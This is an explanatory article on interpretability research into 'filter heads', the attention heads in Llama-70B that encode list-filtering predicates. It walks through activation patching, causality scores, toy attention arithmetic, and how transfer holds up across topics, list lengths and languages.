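# Whether functional-programming-like operations found in language models carry over across formats, languages and tasks

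## What does it mean to say that a language model filters a list?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by repeatedly estimating what comes next. People often ask such models to pick something out of a list, such as the fruit among several objects or the actor among several famous people. Computer programs can do this with `filter`, a basic operation in functional programming. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, have begun to ask whether language models contain anything comparable.

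Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, reported that at least one functional-programming-like operation, filtering a list, carries over between contexts. In Llama-70B they found a small set of components that hold a criterion such as "is a fruit". They could copy that criterion from one prompt and apply it to a different list, in a different layout or language and, to some extent, in a different task. How much this shows depends on what "general operation" means, and explaining that requires some terms from programming and network design.

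### Filter, map and reduce

Functional programming builds a program out of functions, each of which takes an input and returns an output, ideally without changing anything else. Kuchling's *Functional Programming HOWTO*, part of Python's official documentation, describes `map`, which transforms every item of a list, `filter`, which keeps the items that meet a condition, and `reduce`, which combines the items one by one into a single result. The condition in a filter is a *predicate*, a function that takes an item and returns true or false.

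Take a request from the test set of Sen Sharma and colleagues: "Options: Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen. Find the fruit". A Python programmer could write it like this:

```python
from functools import reduce

options = ["Bus", "Peach", "Scooter", "Phone", "Pen"]
kind_of = {"Bus": "vehicle", "Peach": "fruit", "Scooter": "vehicle",
           "Phone": "device", "Pen": "stationery"}

def add_kind(item):          return (item, kind_of[item])
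def is_fruit(pair):          return pair[1] == "fruit"
def keep_name(answer, pair): return pair[0]

labelled = map(add_kind, options)
fruits   = filter(is_fruit, labelled)
answer   = reduce(keep_name, fruits, None)    # "Peach"
```

The `map` line attaches to each item its stored information, the `filter` line removes everything that is not a fruit, and the `reduce` line turns what remains into an answer. The programmer can find a vehicle instead by changing only the predicate, or count the fruits by changing only the last step. `is_fruit` works on any list of labelled items, whatever the program does with the fruits afterwards, so it makes sense to call filtering a general operation in a program.

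Sen Sharma and colleagues describe the language model's procedure in the same three steps. The model first adds associations to its internal record of each item (a peach is a fruit, is edible and grows on trees), then selects, then produces an answer in the form the question requires. Earlier research had already documented the first step, so they concentrated on the selection.

When the work happens also matters. In the code above, the `map` and `filter` lines only set up a procedure, and Python doesn't test the items until `reduce` iterates over them. This is *lazy evaluation*, an idea that goes back at least to Henderson and Morris's *A Lazy Evaluator* of 1976. *Eager evaluation* does the work immediately. If the `filter` line were replaced with `[pair for pair in labelled if is_fruit(pair)]`, Python would test all five items when it reached that line and store the result. Both versions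 return "Peach", but they hold different things in memory along the way. A lazy program has to keep the predicate until the end, whereas an eager one can discard it after testing the items and keep only the results of the tests.

### The parts of a transformer

Llama-70B is a transformer, as are most current language models. It cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector, that is, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of *layers*, 80 of them in Llama-70B. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum at each token the *residual stream*. They think of it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless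 some layer deletes it. For a single token, layer $\ell$ does this:

$$h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + m^{\ell} + \sum_j a^{\ell j}$$

Here $h^{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream entering the layer. The MLP, a small network that processes each token separately, produces $m^{\ell}$, and the layer's $j$-th *attention head* produces $a^{\ell j}$. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

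Attention heads are the parts that carry information from one token to another. Each head computes three vectors from the residual stream at every token: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To update token $t$, the head compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens it may read from, and takes a weighted average of their values:

$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{t,i} = \operatorname{softmax}_i\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

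This is the formula from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, written for one token at a time. The dot product $q_t \cdot k_i$ is large when the query and key point in similar directions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each vector, keeps the scores from growing with that number. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the weights are positive and sum to one. A further matrix then converts the weighted average into the vector $a^{\ell j}$ that the head adds to the residual stream.

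An example with invented numbers shows how this could amount to filtering. Suppose that at the end of the fruit prompt one head's scaled scores are 4 for "Peach" and 0 for each of the four other items, and ignore the remaining tokens. Since $e^4$ is about 54.6 and $e^0$ is 1, "Peach" gets a weight of $54.6/58.6$, or 93%, and each other item gets under 2%. The head then adds to the final token a vector that consists almost entirely of information about the peach. A query that stands for "is a fruit", compared with keys that stand for what each item is, would act as a predicate. The components that Sen Sharma and colleagues call *filter heads* are attention heads of roughly this kind. Elhage and colleagues stress that a head's choice of which tokens to read from is separable from what it copies from them. The selection therefore depends on the queries and keys, and the values are used only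 afterwards.

The condition $i \le t$ in the sum is the *causal mask*, which lets a token read only from itself and earlier tokens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, depicts the table of attention weights as a triangle with nothing above the diagonal. In "Options: Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen. Find the fruit", the vectors at "Peach" cannot depend on the question, because the question comes later. If the question comes first, they can, which makes eager evaluation possible.

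### Activation patching

A head's attention pattern is weak evidence of how the model uses the head's output. A head might put nearly all its weight on "Peach" while the answer comes from somewhere else. To find out what a vector causes, researchers replace it and see whether the model's output changes. This method, called *activation patching*, takes three runs of the model.

The *source prompt* is the fruit request above, whose answer is "Peach". The *destination prompt* is "Options: Ambulance, Knife, Cherry, Lamp, Shirt. Find the vehicle", whose answer is "Ambulance".

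1. The researcher runs the model on the source prompt and saves the query vectors of certain heads at the last token.
2. She runs the model on the destination prompt and records its normal answer.
3. She runs the destination prompt again, but overwrites the query vectors of those heads at the last token with the saved ones. Everything else about the prompt stays the same.

Each possible answer in the third run has a different explanation. "Cherry" means that the saved vectors carried the predicate "is a fruit", which the model then applied to a new list. "Knife" would point to position, since the knife is second in its list, as the peach was in the source list. "Peach", which is not in the destination list, would mean that the vectors carried a finished answer. "Ambulance" means that the swap did not change the outcome, either because the vectors carry nothing relevant or because other parts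 of the model outweighed them.

Sen Sharma and colleagues built their prompt pairs this way. The two lists share no items, the two predicates differ, and the destination list always contains an item that fits the source predicate. They also made sure the source answer, the normal destination answer and the answer expected after patching were three different items, so a model that ignored the patch could not be counted as a success.

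### Three things that "generalises" can mean

The claim that a model's filtering generalises from English to French, or from one-line lists to bulleted ones, could mean any of three things.

- **The answers stay correct.** The model picks the right item in the new setting as well as in the old one. Accuracy on new prompts settles this.
- **The same components do the work.** The heads that the model relies on for English lists are also the ones it relies on for French lists. Researchers can check by switching those heads off and seeing which answers suffer.
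- **A representation carries over.** A vector from an English prompt still has its effect when a researcher patches it into a French one.

Correct answers do not imply either of the other two. For example, a model could get 99 out of 100 list questions right in both English and French while using a different mechanism for each language. For English lists, heads in layer 35 might form a query for the category and match it against the items. For French lists, a different group of heads in layer 50 might select the items, using associations between French words that the model learned separately and a different internal code for each category. Switching off the English heads would then not harm the French answers. Copying the English "is a fruit" vector into a French prompt would also have no effect, because the heads in layer 35 do not influence the answer there and the heads in layer 50 use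 another code. The model would have learned two separate ways to filter lists, but a user who saw only the answers could not tell.

Shared components do not guarantee a representation that carries over between languages. The same attention heads could filter lists in both English and French but encode "is a fruit" as unrelated vectors in the two languages.

The neuroscientist David Marr separated such claims into three levels, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies to language models. The computational level describes what problem a system solves, the algorithmic level describes what representations and procedure it uses to solve it, and the implementation level describes how physical parts carry out the procedure. One of Marr's examples was a cash register. At the computational level it does addition, which is why the order of the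 goods does not affect the bill. But you cannot tell from a correct bill whether the machine adds digit by digit and carries, or counts up one penny at a time.

Likewise, "return the items that satisfy the predicate" describes filtering at the computational level, and both the lazy and the eager program satisfy it. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that Llama-70B scored 99.32% on 1,024 object-category questions whether the question came before or after the list, yet their patching experiments suggest that the model uses different procedures in the two cases. This is consistent with an earlier, four-level version of the scheme, which Marr and Poggio presented in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*. They held that the choice of algorithm depends on the available mechanisms as well as on the problem, and in a transformer word order affects what is available at each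 token.

A model's errors can reveal more about its procedure than its correct answers do. Ku and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the right answer was 30 but 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. An ordinary counting loop would not fail like that, so the errors alone rule it out. But a score of 99.32% on 1,024 questions leaves only seven errors, too few to infer much about the procedure, which is a good reason to examine the model's internal computations.

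Ku and colleagues class activation patching as a tool for the implementation level, whereas "the model runs a filter" is a claim about the algorithm. Inferring the algorithm from patching results requires a further argument, which can be wrong even when the experiment is sound.

### Two expectations

Sen Sharma and colleagues take their results to suggest that transformers develop "modular computational primitives rather than task-specific heuristics". Either would be a reasonable guess about what training produces.

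One reason to expect reusable operations is that they are efficient. The model applies the same weights to every prompt, and later layers can use anything an earlier layer writes into the residual stream. A single mechanism for comparing items with a criterion could therefore serve thousands of kinds of request. Programmers reuse functions deliberately. Kuchling notes that some functions are unavoidably specific to one application, but others are useful in many programs, and programmers gradually collect these into a personal library.

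A language model may learn separate tricks for filtering different lists, because training rewards it for predicting the next token, and a hundred narrow routines that each work on one kind of prompt may earn as much reward as one general routine. Programmers value modular code because they have to read and debug it, but training does not reward a model for being easy to read or debug.

The two expectations can imply the same accuracy but different results from interventions. If filtering is a reusable operation, the "is a fruit" vector from a one-line English prompt should work in a bulleted French one with little loss, and switching off the heads that use it should impair every kind of filtering. If the model has a separate procedure for each kind of prompt, the transfer should fail when the layout or language changes, even if the model still answers correctly. A model could also fall in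 between, with a few fairly general procedures that each cover certain conditions. Transfer would then succeed across a wide range of prompts but fail between prompts that use different procedures, so an average over all the tests would describe the model poorly.

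## How do filter heads pick out the matching item?

The clearest example of a filter head in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is head 19 of layer 35. When the model is asked to find the fruit among a cherry, a knife, pants and an ambulance, the head's attention at the last token falls mainly on "Cherry". When it is asked to find the vehicle among a binder, a peach, a watch, a scooter and a phone, the attention falls mainly on "Scooter". Sen Sharma and colleagues then reran the second prompt with the head's query from the first. The attention moved to "Peach", even though the question was still about a vehicle and the first prompt doesn't mention peaches.

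### From the list to the answer

The model prepares for this comparison over many layers. For example, the prompt might be "Options: Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen. Find the fruit", with "Answer:" on a new line. By the time a filter head acts, the vector at "Peach" already includes the model's stored associations with peaches. The model added these without using the question, which comes later in the prompt, and only the association with fruit is relevant to the answer.

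The model has to produce its answer from the vector at the final colon. The colon itself contains no information about fruit, so by the middle layers other parts of the model must already have moved the content of the question there. A filter head multiplies the vector at the colon by its query matrix to get a query that encodes the predicate. It also multiplies the vector at each token it can read from by its key matrix to get keys that encode what kind of thing each item is. Both multiplications discard a lot of information, since they reduce a residual stream vector of 8,192 entries to a query or key of 128. The dot product of query and key is highest for the peach, so softmax gives the peach the most attention weight. The head then adds information about the peach, apparently including its place in the list, to the residual stream at the colon. Later layers use this information to produce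 the word "Peach".

A coarser patching experiment shows roughly when this happens. Sen Sharma and colleagues copied the entire residual stream at the last two tokens from a source prompt into a destination prompt, one layer at a time. When they did this in the middle layers, roughly 30 to 55, the model chose the destination item that fits the source predicate in about 70% of cases. When they did it after layer 60, the model gave the source prompt's answer. The predicate is therefore present at the last tokens in the middle layers, and the answer is determined by about layer 60. The ten heads with the largest individual effects on the choice all lie between layers 29 and 42.

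### A toy head with two dimensions

A head with two-dimensional vectors can illustrate the arithmetic. The first entry stands for "fruit" and the second for "vehicle". The query for "is a fruit" is $(2,0)$ and the query for "is a vehicle" is $(0,2)$. The peach has the key $(3,0)$, the scooter has $(0,3)$, and the watch, which is neither, has $(0,0)$.

With the fruit query, the dot product for the peach is $2 \times 3 + 0 \times 0 = 6$, and for the scooter and the watch it is 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k} = \sqrt{2}$ gives the peach a score of 4.24. Since $e^{4.24}$ is about 69.6 and $e^0$ is 1, the peach's attention weight is

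$$\frac{69.6}{69.6 + 1 + 1} \approx 0.972.$$

If a researcher replaces the fruit query with the vehicle query and leaves the keys alone, the same calculation gives that weight to the scooter:

| Query | Peach $(3,0)$ | Scooter $(0,3)$ | Watch $(0,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is a fruit", $(2,0)$ | 97.2% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| "is a vehicle", $(0,2)$ | 1.4% | 97.2% | 1.4% |

The query's direction determines which item gets the most attention, and its length affects how sharply attention concentrates on that item. With a fruit query of $(1,0)$, the peach would get only about 81% of the attention.

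Real heads resemble this toy more than one might expect. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, examined heads of this kind in two smaller models, Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. They wrote 2,000 prompts, each with a list of items from several categories followed by a question about one category. In each model they picked the three heads with the highest ratio of attention on the requested items to attention on the rest. Then they computed, for each category,

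$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{item matches}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{item does not match}].$$

The matrix $q k^\top$ contains the product of each query entry with each key entry. Averaging it over matching items and subtracting the average over the others leaves the part of the query-key relationship that is specific to a match. The resulting matrix had rank one for each of the categories fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, so a single direction in the query pairs with a single direction in the key, as in the toy example, where "fruit" has its own entry.

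The rank alone is weak evidence. If the query for "fruit" were identical in every prompt, $\Delta C$ would equal that query multiplied by a difference between two average keys, so it would have rank one whatever the keys looked like. An intervention by Lee and colleagues provides stronger evidence. In 1,000 test prompts, they took one item that matched the question and one that did not, and swapped only the components of the two items' keys in the five category directions. Attention moved from the matching item towards the other one, much more than when they swapped components in five random directions.

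The exchange left some attention in place, whereas the same kind of exchange moved all of it in an artificial task where Lee and colleagues had built all the relevant features themselves. They infer that the language models' keys contain further features that these heads use, which neither the five directions nor the artificial task captures. The experiment also measured only attention, in heads they had selected for their attention, so it shows how such heads distribute their weight but not whether the answer depends on them.

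### Finding the heads by their effects

Llama-70B has 5,120 attention heads, 64 in each of its 80 layers. To find the ones that matter for the answer, Sen Sharma and colleagues began by patching them individually. They copied one head's query from a source prompt into a destination prompt and measured the change in the target item's *logit*, the score the model gives it before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The target is the item in the destination list that fits the source predicate. For example, if the source prompt asks for a fruit and the destination prompt asks for a vehicle, the target could be "Cherry".

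Head 19 of layer 35 raised the target's logit by 3.55 on average. Three other heads raised it by 1.1 to 1.4, and the next by 0.61. Only sixteen heads in the final set had an individual effect above 0.1.

Even the largest of these is often too weak to change the answer. Suppose "Ambulance" leads "Cherry" by 8 points in the normal run. Patching the best head cuts the lead to about 4.5, so the model still answers "Ambulance". The other filter heads still carry "is a vehicle" and counteract the change. Language models also have backup mechanisms: some components compensate when a researcher interferes with others. An experimenter who patched one head at a time and looked only at the answers could easily conclude that no head carries the predicate.

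Patching the right combination of heads would solve this, but there are $2^{5120}$ possible combinations. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a *mask*, which has one switch $m^{\ell j}$ for every head $j$ in every layer $\ell$. In the patched run, each head's query at the last token becomes

$$q^{\ell j} \leftarrow m^{\ell j}\, q^{\ell j}_{\text{src}} + (1 - m^{\ell j})\, q^{\ell j}_{\text{dest}}.$$

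A head whose switch is 1 gets its query from the source prompt, and a head whose switch is 0 keeps its own. Training adjusts all the switches together to minimise a loss with this general shape:

$$\mathcal{L} = -z_{\text{target}} + R_{\text{others}} + \lambda \sum_{\ell, j} m^{\ell j}$$

Here $z_{\text{target}}$ is the logit of the target item, "Cherry", in the patched run, and the loss falls as this logit rises. $R_{\text{others}}$ penalises high logits for the other items in the destination list. The last term, the sparsity term, adds a penalty for each head switched on, and $\lambda$ sets the size of that penalty. Without this term, training could switch on heads that contribute nothing, and the mask would be of little use for locating the predicate.

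The mask was trained on 1,024 examples of a single task, choosing the one object of a given type from a single-line English list placed before the question. It selected 79 heads, about 1.5% of the total. Switching these heads off severely reduces the model's accuracy on this task, which shows that the model normally uses them to do it.

The loss used to select the heads does not include attention, so a head could have been selected for raising the target's logit wherever its attention fell. But when Sen Sharma and colleagues summed the attention of the selected heads, it consistently fell on the items that satisfy the predicate. Together, these two observations are better evidence than either alone. Lee and colleagues instead selected heads by their attention, then examined how queries and keys produce it, and also found vectors organised by category.

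The count of 79 heads is less certain than the mechanism, because a different $\lambda$ would probably have given a longer or shorter list. When the researchers ranked the 79 heads by individual effect, the effects dropped below zero at the 38th. Some of the remaining heads may help only in combination or may suppress competing items, and some may have been selected by chance. The individual effects of the four strongest heads sum to 7.3, while patching the whole set raises the target's logit by 9.03. These effects need not add up, and the two measurements differ in some details, but the comparison suggests that a few heads produce most of the effect.

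### The causality score

The measure behind most of the claims about filter heads is the *causality score*. For one pair of prompts, the researchers patch the source queries of all the selected heads into the destination prompt at once. Then they check which item in the destination list has the highest logit:

$$c^{*} = \underset{c \,\in\, \text{destination list}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; z_{\text{patched}}(c), \qquad
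\text{causality} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c^{*} = c_{\text{target}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reported score is the share of all pairs in which the patched model prefers the target item. The comparison includes only the items in the list, each identified by the first token of its name.

Without a patch, the model would score 0 on this measure. The test includes only prompts that the model answers correctly, so it would pick the vehicle every time. Guessing at random from a list of five would score about 0.2.

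In 442 of 512 pairs of object-type prompts (a score of 0.863), replacing the queries of the 79 heads, which are 1.5% of the model's heads, made the model answer one prompt's question about the other prompt's list. If the other logits did not change, a rise of 9.03 in the target's logit would multiply its odds by more than 8,000. Sen Sharma and colleagues note that most of their scores come from a single random draw of examples, so gaps of two or three points between scores mean little.

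The researchers trained the mask by replacing queries only at the final colon, but in the test they replaced them at both "Answer" and the colon to limit the information that could leak in from the unpatched token. This raised the score modestly from the 0.819 they got with the colon alone.

When a transfer failed, the patched model sometimes picked the item in the same position as the answer in the source list. The query evidently carried some information about position, an order ID, along with the predicate. The researchers therefore averaged the queries from several versions of each source prompt, with the correct answer in a different position in each. Averaging preserves the predicate, which is the same in every version, while the positions tend to cancel out. This raised the scores by 7 to 10 points.

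The researchers suggest that the leak comes from earlier filter heads. Filter heads occupy several layers, and a head in layer 39 forms its query from a residual stream to which the heads in layer 35 have already added their results. If those results include "the second item", the later query can pick that up, so a late filter head's query may carry part of the answer as well as the question. The leak does not come from the way Llama-70B encodes word order. The model does this by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, and the researchers copied the queries before that rotation.

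### Other explanations for the transfer

Suppose the source prompt asks for a fruit, the answer is "Plum", and the patched model then picks "Apple" from a list that also contains a watch. The query might encode "is a fruit", or it might encode "plum", with the apple chosen because it resembles a plum more than a watch does. Both explanations predict the same result whenever the source list contains an answer.

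To separate them, Sen Sharma and colleagues used source prompts that ask for a fruit when the list has none, so there is no plum for the query to represent. The transfer still worked in 410 of 512 cases, a score of 0.80, and raised the target's logit by 8.08. Since the transfer doesn't need a specific answer from the source list, resemblance to that answer can't be the general explanation.

Alternatively, the patched heads might not select anything from the list. They might make every fruit word more likely, which would favour the only fruit in the list. In that case, the keys of the filter heads would be irrelevant. To test this, the researchers patched in the source query as before and also swapped the target item's key in the filter heads with the key of an item that satisfies neither predicate.

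In the toy head, this means giving the watch the key $(3,0)$ and the peach the key $(0,0)$ while the query is $(2,0)$. The watch now gets 97.2% of the attention. The values stay where they were, so the head passes on information about the watch. A general push towards fruit would still favour the peach, but if the head matches queries to keys, the model should answer "Watch", an item that neither question asked for. The model preferred the item with the swapped key in 432 of 552 examples, a score of 0.783. The test used only single-token items.

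This experiment, however, exchanged whole keys, which may contain more than an item's category, so it shows that the choice depends on something in the keys but not what that is. Lee and colleagues partly filled this gap by exchanging only the category directions and leaving the rest of each key in place. The two results complement each other but don't quite amount to one complete test, because theirs concerns attention in smaller models and the key swap concerns answers in Llama-70B.

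In a third experiment with the queries, Sen Sharma and colleagues tested whether the heads need an exact copy of a query that the model itself has produced. They added the queries from two source prompts, such as one for finding a fruit and one for finding a vehicle, and patched the sum into a third prompt with a different target. The list in that prompt contained exactly one item that fit either of the two source predicates. The model chose that item in 334 of 512 cases, a score of 0.652, and the item's logit rose by 6.75 on average.

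The toy example shows why adding queries can work. The sum of $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ is $(2,2)$, which has a dot product of 6 with the peach, 6 with the scooter and 0 with the watch. The peach and the scooter each get 49.6% of the attention and the watch gets 0.7%. Adding queries would fail if each had to match exactly, so the heads must be able to work with queries that no single prompt produced. However, the score is lower for the combined query than for a single predicate, and the linearity of the dot product makes part of the outcome automatic, so the result does not establish that the model can compute "fruit or vehicle" this way.

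### How much of a query the transfer needs

Copying all 128 entries of a query may bring over much more than a predicate. The researchers therefore also looked for a smaller unit than the head. If one ignores the rotation for word order, a head's query matrix and key matrix combine into a single matrix $W_{QK}$, which takes the vector at the colon and the vector at an item and returns their match score. Singular value decomposition, a standard method from linear algebra, splits that matrix into simple terms:

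$$\text{score} = \sum_{i} \sigma_i \,(h_{\text{colon}} \cdot u_i)(h_{\text{item}} \cdot v_i)$$

Each term is a weight, $\sigma_i$, times how far the colon's vector points in one direction, $u_i$, times how far the item's vector points in a partner direction, $v_i$. A head in Llama-70B has at most 128 such terms. One might compare "the question is about fruit" with "this is a fruit", and another might compare something unrelated.

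Sen Sharma and colleagues trained a second mask, this time with a switch for each term in each head. In the patched run, they replaced only the selected terms on the query side and kept everything else from the destination prompt. Using all the selected terms gave a score of 0.627. Leaving out the heads in layer 52 and above raised it to 0.811, and using only terms from the filter heads gave 0.766.

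The researchers obtained these scores, which are lower than 0.863, without averaging the source queries over answer positions. Averaging raised scores by 7 to 10 points elsewhere, so whole queries would probably score between 0.76 and 0.80 without it. On that basis, transferring a selected part of each filter head's query works about as well as transferring the whole query.

The trained mask over terms selected parts of the late layers that made the result worse, which the researchers attribute to noise. And 0.811 is higher than 0.766, which suggests that some useful terms lie in heads outside the set of 79. Both are reasons to doubt that trained masks select exactly the right components, and to treat that set as a good approximation.

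### Comparison with other kinds of attention head

Filter heads might have been one of the specialised types of attention head that researchers had already described. *Function vector heads* carry a representation of a task that the prompt demonstrates with examples, such as giving the opposite of a word. *Token induction heads* continue repeated text by finding where the current token appeared earlier in the prompt and copying what followed it. *Concept induction heads* copy whole words or concepts that may span several tokens. Sen Sharma and colleagues located the heads of each type in Llama-70B, took 79 of each, and ran the same query transfer on object-type prompts.

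| Heads (79 of each) | Causality score | Change in the target's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0.863 | +9.03 |
| Concept induction | 0.080 | +5.23 |
| Function vector | 0.002 | −2.13 |
| Token induction | 0.00 | −3.23 |
| Random | 0.00 | −0.96 |

The random heads show that the result does not come merely from overwriting 79 queries, which might have made the model drop its normal answer. Function vector heads succeeded in about one pair out of 512. Filter heads and function vector heads both cluster in the middle layers, but only 7 of the 79 filter heads are also function vector heads, and only one is a concept induction head.

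Patching the queries of the concept induction heads raised the target's logit by 5.23, more than half the increase from patching the filter heads, but seldom lifted it above the normal answer's. The concept induction heads' score of 0.080 misses this partial effect because it counts only changes of answer. Their queries may well carry some information about the category the question asks for.

The comparison is also narrower than it appears from the table, because it tests every type of head by its queries. Function vector heads are known to act through their outputs, which researchers add up and insert into other prompts to make the model perform a task. A score near zero means that their queries do not carry the predicate. These heads may still contribute to list questions in another way, perhaps by representing the form the answer should take, since the model's accuracy fell by 12% when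 Sen Sharma and colleagues switched them off.

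## Does the mechanism hold for other items, languages and models?

Sen Sharma and colleagues found all 79 filter heads in Llama-70B using one kind of request, in which the model picks the object of a given type from a one-line English list. The types are everyday ones, such as fruit, vehicles, clothing and kitchen appliances, so the heads might be specialized for household vocabulary. To test this, the researchers kept the same heads and changed the subject of the questions, the length of the lists and the language. They also repeated the search for filter heads in three other models.

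### Professions, countries and rhymes

The researchers used new prompts to test whether heads chosen for their role in prompts about objects also carry other kinds of predicate. One prompt lists Neymar, Hillary Clinton and Clint Eastwood and asks which is an actor. Others ask who in a list comes from China, which landmark is in Peru, or which word rhymes with "glue". The source and destination prompts in each test ask the same kind of question. For example, the researchers might copy the query for "is an actor" into a prompt that asks for an athlete, but they did not copy "is a fruit" into a list of people.

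| The question asks about | Causality score | Change in the target's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Object type | 0.863 | +9.03 |
| Profession | 0.836 | +7.33 |
| Country of a landmark | 0.576 | +7.02 |
| Nationality | 0.504 | +5.04 |
| Rhyme | 0.041 | +0.65 |

The scores for professions and objects are so close that the difference means little. When Sen Sharma and colleagues transferred only the parts of the filter heads' queries that they had selected using object questions, the scores were also close, at 0.752 for professions and 0.766 for objects. So the two kinds of question seem to share parts of heads as well as whole heads.

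The same test shows that a search on one task can also pick up features peculiar to that task. The parts the search selected in layers 52 and above had lowered the score on objects, and they lowered it about twice as much on professions, where leaving them out raised the score from 0.420 to 0.773.

The low scores for nationality and landmarks are harder to interpret. Missing knowledge can't explain them, because Llama-70B normally answers 99.22% of the nationality questions and all 1,024 of the landmark questions correctly. Yet in more than 40% of landmark pairs, replacing the filter heads' queries does not make the model pick the landmark in the source prompt's country.

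The logits suggest that the landmark score understates what these heads carry. Patching raises the target landmark's logit by 7.02 on average, nearly as much as for professions, but the target becomes the top answer far less often. The score ignores any rise too small to change the answer. The filter heads may therefore carry "is in Peru" fairly well while other parts of the model still promote the original answer.

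### Why a reminder improves the transfer

Adding one line before the list raised both scores. For people, the line was "Recall the nationality of these people:", and for landmarks, it asked the model to recall which country each one is in. The nationality score rose from 0.504 to 0.625 (258 to 320 of 512 pairs), and the landmark score rose from 0.576 to 0.670 (295 to 343 of 512). With samples this size, chance typically shifts the difference between two scores by about 3 points, so gains of 12 and 9 points are probably real.

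A filter head can match only what an item's vector already contains when the head acts, which for the strongest head is in layer 35. The key at "Jet Li" can include "Chinese" only if earlier layers have added it to the vector there. Otherwise, even a perfect query for "is from China" has nothing to match. The reminder comes before the names, so the model can use it while processing them. But it doesn't mention China, so the model can't yet mark anyone as the answer and can only make the nationalities more available to the head.

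The toy head from earlier gives a sense of the size of this effect. With the fruit query $(2,0)$, a peach with the key $(3,0)$ got 97.2% of the attention against two items with no fruit content. If the model had stored the association only a third as strongly, the key would be $(1,0)$ and the peach's share would be

$$\frac{e^{2/\sqrt{2}}}{e^{2/\sqrt{2}} + 1 + 1} \approx \frac{4.11}{6.11} \approx 0.67.$$

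The query is unchanged, but a third of the content in the head's output now comes from the wrong items.

This would also explain why models do well on professions without a reminder. A model probably associates Clint Eastwood with acting first, whereas his nationality is one of many facts it could retrieve if asked. In terms of the Python program, `filter` can use only what `map` has already attached to each item. Training determines which facts the model is likely to attach, and the request comes too late to change that.

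However, the experiment does not isolate the keys, because the last token can also attend to the reminder, which may sharpen the query. A cleaner test would patch the item vectors from a prompt with the reminder into one without it, without patching the final token. Even with the reminder, both scores stay about 0.2 below the score for objects. Either the one-line reminder doesn't fully bring out the facts, or the model answers these questions partly through another mechanism.

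Information leaking in from the token before the colon is unlikely to be causing the remaining gap. With the reminder, patching only the colon gave 0.629 for nationality and 0.678 for landmarks, almost the same as patching both tokens.

### Sound and spelling

The transfer fails almost completely on rhyme, where the score is 0.041 (about 21 of 512 pairs) and the target's logit hardly changes. The model can find the rhyming word in these prompts, but it evidently does not rely on the queries of these 79 heads to do so.

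Sen Sharma and colleagues describe similar failures when the question concerns the number of letters in a word or alphabetical order. For these they show only attention patterns, in which the heads do not focus on the correct item as they do for fruit. The heads' combined attention does fall on the right items for several requests outside the main tests, including negated conditions, logical deduction, mathematical reasoning and finding the odd one out. Both sets of examples are illustrations and don't provide a success rate. The rhyme score, which comes from patching, is much firmer evidence than these attention patterns.

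The researchers conclude that filter heads matter for conditions on meaning but not for conditions on sound or spelling. This fits what Lee and colleagues found in smaller models, where the keys of comparable heads contained separate directions for categories such as fruits and animals. A key leaves out most of what an item's vector contains, and the keys of heads that specialise in meaning may well leave out how a word sounds.

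But the researchers trained the mask on object questions, which didn't favor selecting heads that deal with sound. Llama-70B could have other heads that match a query for "rhymes with glue" against keys that encode pronunciation. Training a new mask on rhyme prompts would be a direct way to find out. Until then, the rhyme result shows a limit on what these 79 heads do, but it doesn't show that the model filters by sound in a completely different way.

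It still counts against reading "general filter" literally. Python's `filter` accepts any predicate, and a test for the last two letters of a word is as easy to use as `is_fruit`. The heads in Llama-70B work with many predicates about what things are, provided the model has already identified those things.

### Longer lists

Sen Sharma and colleagues also varied the number of other items in the destination list. With seven others, the score was still close to 0.8, while a random guess among the eight items would be right one time in eight.

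Extending this to much longer lists would be risky, because softmax divides a fixed total of attention among all the items, whereas a filter in a program tests each item separately. In the toy head, the peach gets 97.2% of the attention against two irrelevant items and 90.9% against seven. Against 99 it would get about 41%, still far more than any other single item, but most of the head's output would come from the irrelevant ones. Real heads can counteract this with longer queries or keys, and several heads can reinforce each other, so the toy numbers don't predict how a real model would perform. They do show why success with eight items is weak evidence of success with a hundred.

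### Five languages

The language test asks more of the mechanism than the change of subject did, since the query itself has to cross from one language into another. The researchers took the predicate from a prompt in one language and patched it into a prompt in a second language, using heads they had located with English prompts. They wrote the object questions in English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai, with some help from language models for the translations. They report that the predicate survives the crossing in Llama-70B, and they found the same in Gemma-2-27B, a model from Google. These are the causality scores for Gemma, with the language of the source prompt across the top and the language of the destination prompt down the side:

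| To \ From | English | French | Spanish | Hindi | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.824 | 0.760 | 0.822 | 0.787 | 0.805 |
| French | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.834 | 0.807 |
| Spanish | 0.822 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.816 | 0.816 |
| Hindi | 0.840 | 0.805 | 0.820 | 0.822 | 0.793 |
| Thai | 0.852 | 0.807 | 0.818 | 0.838 | 0.797 |

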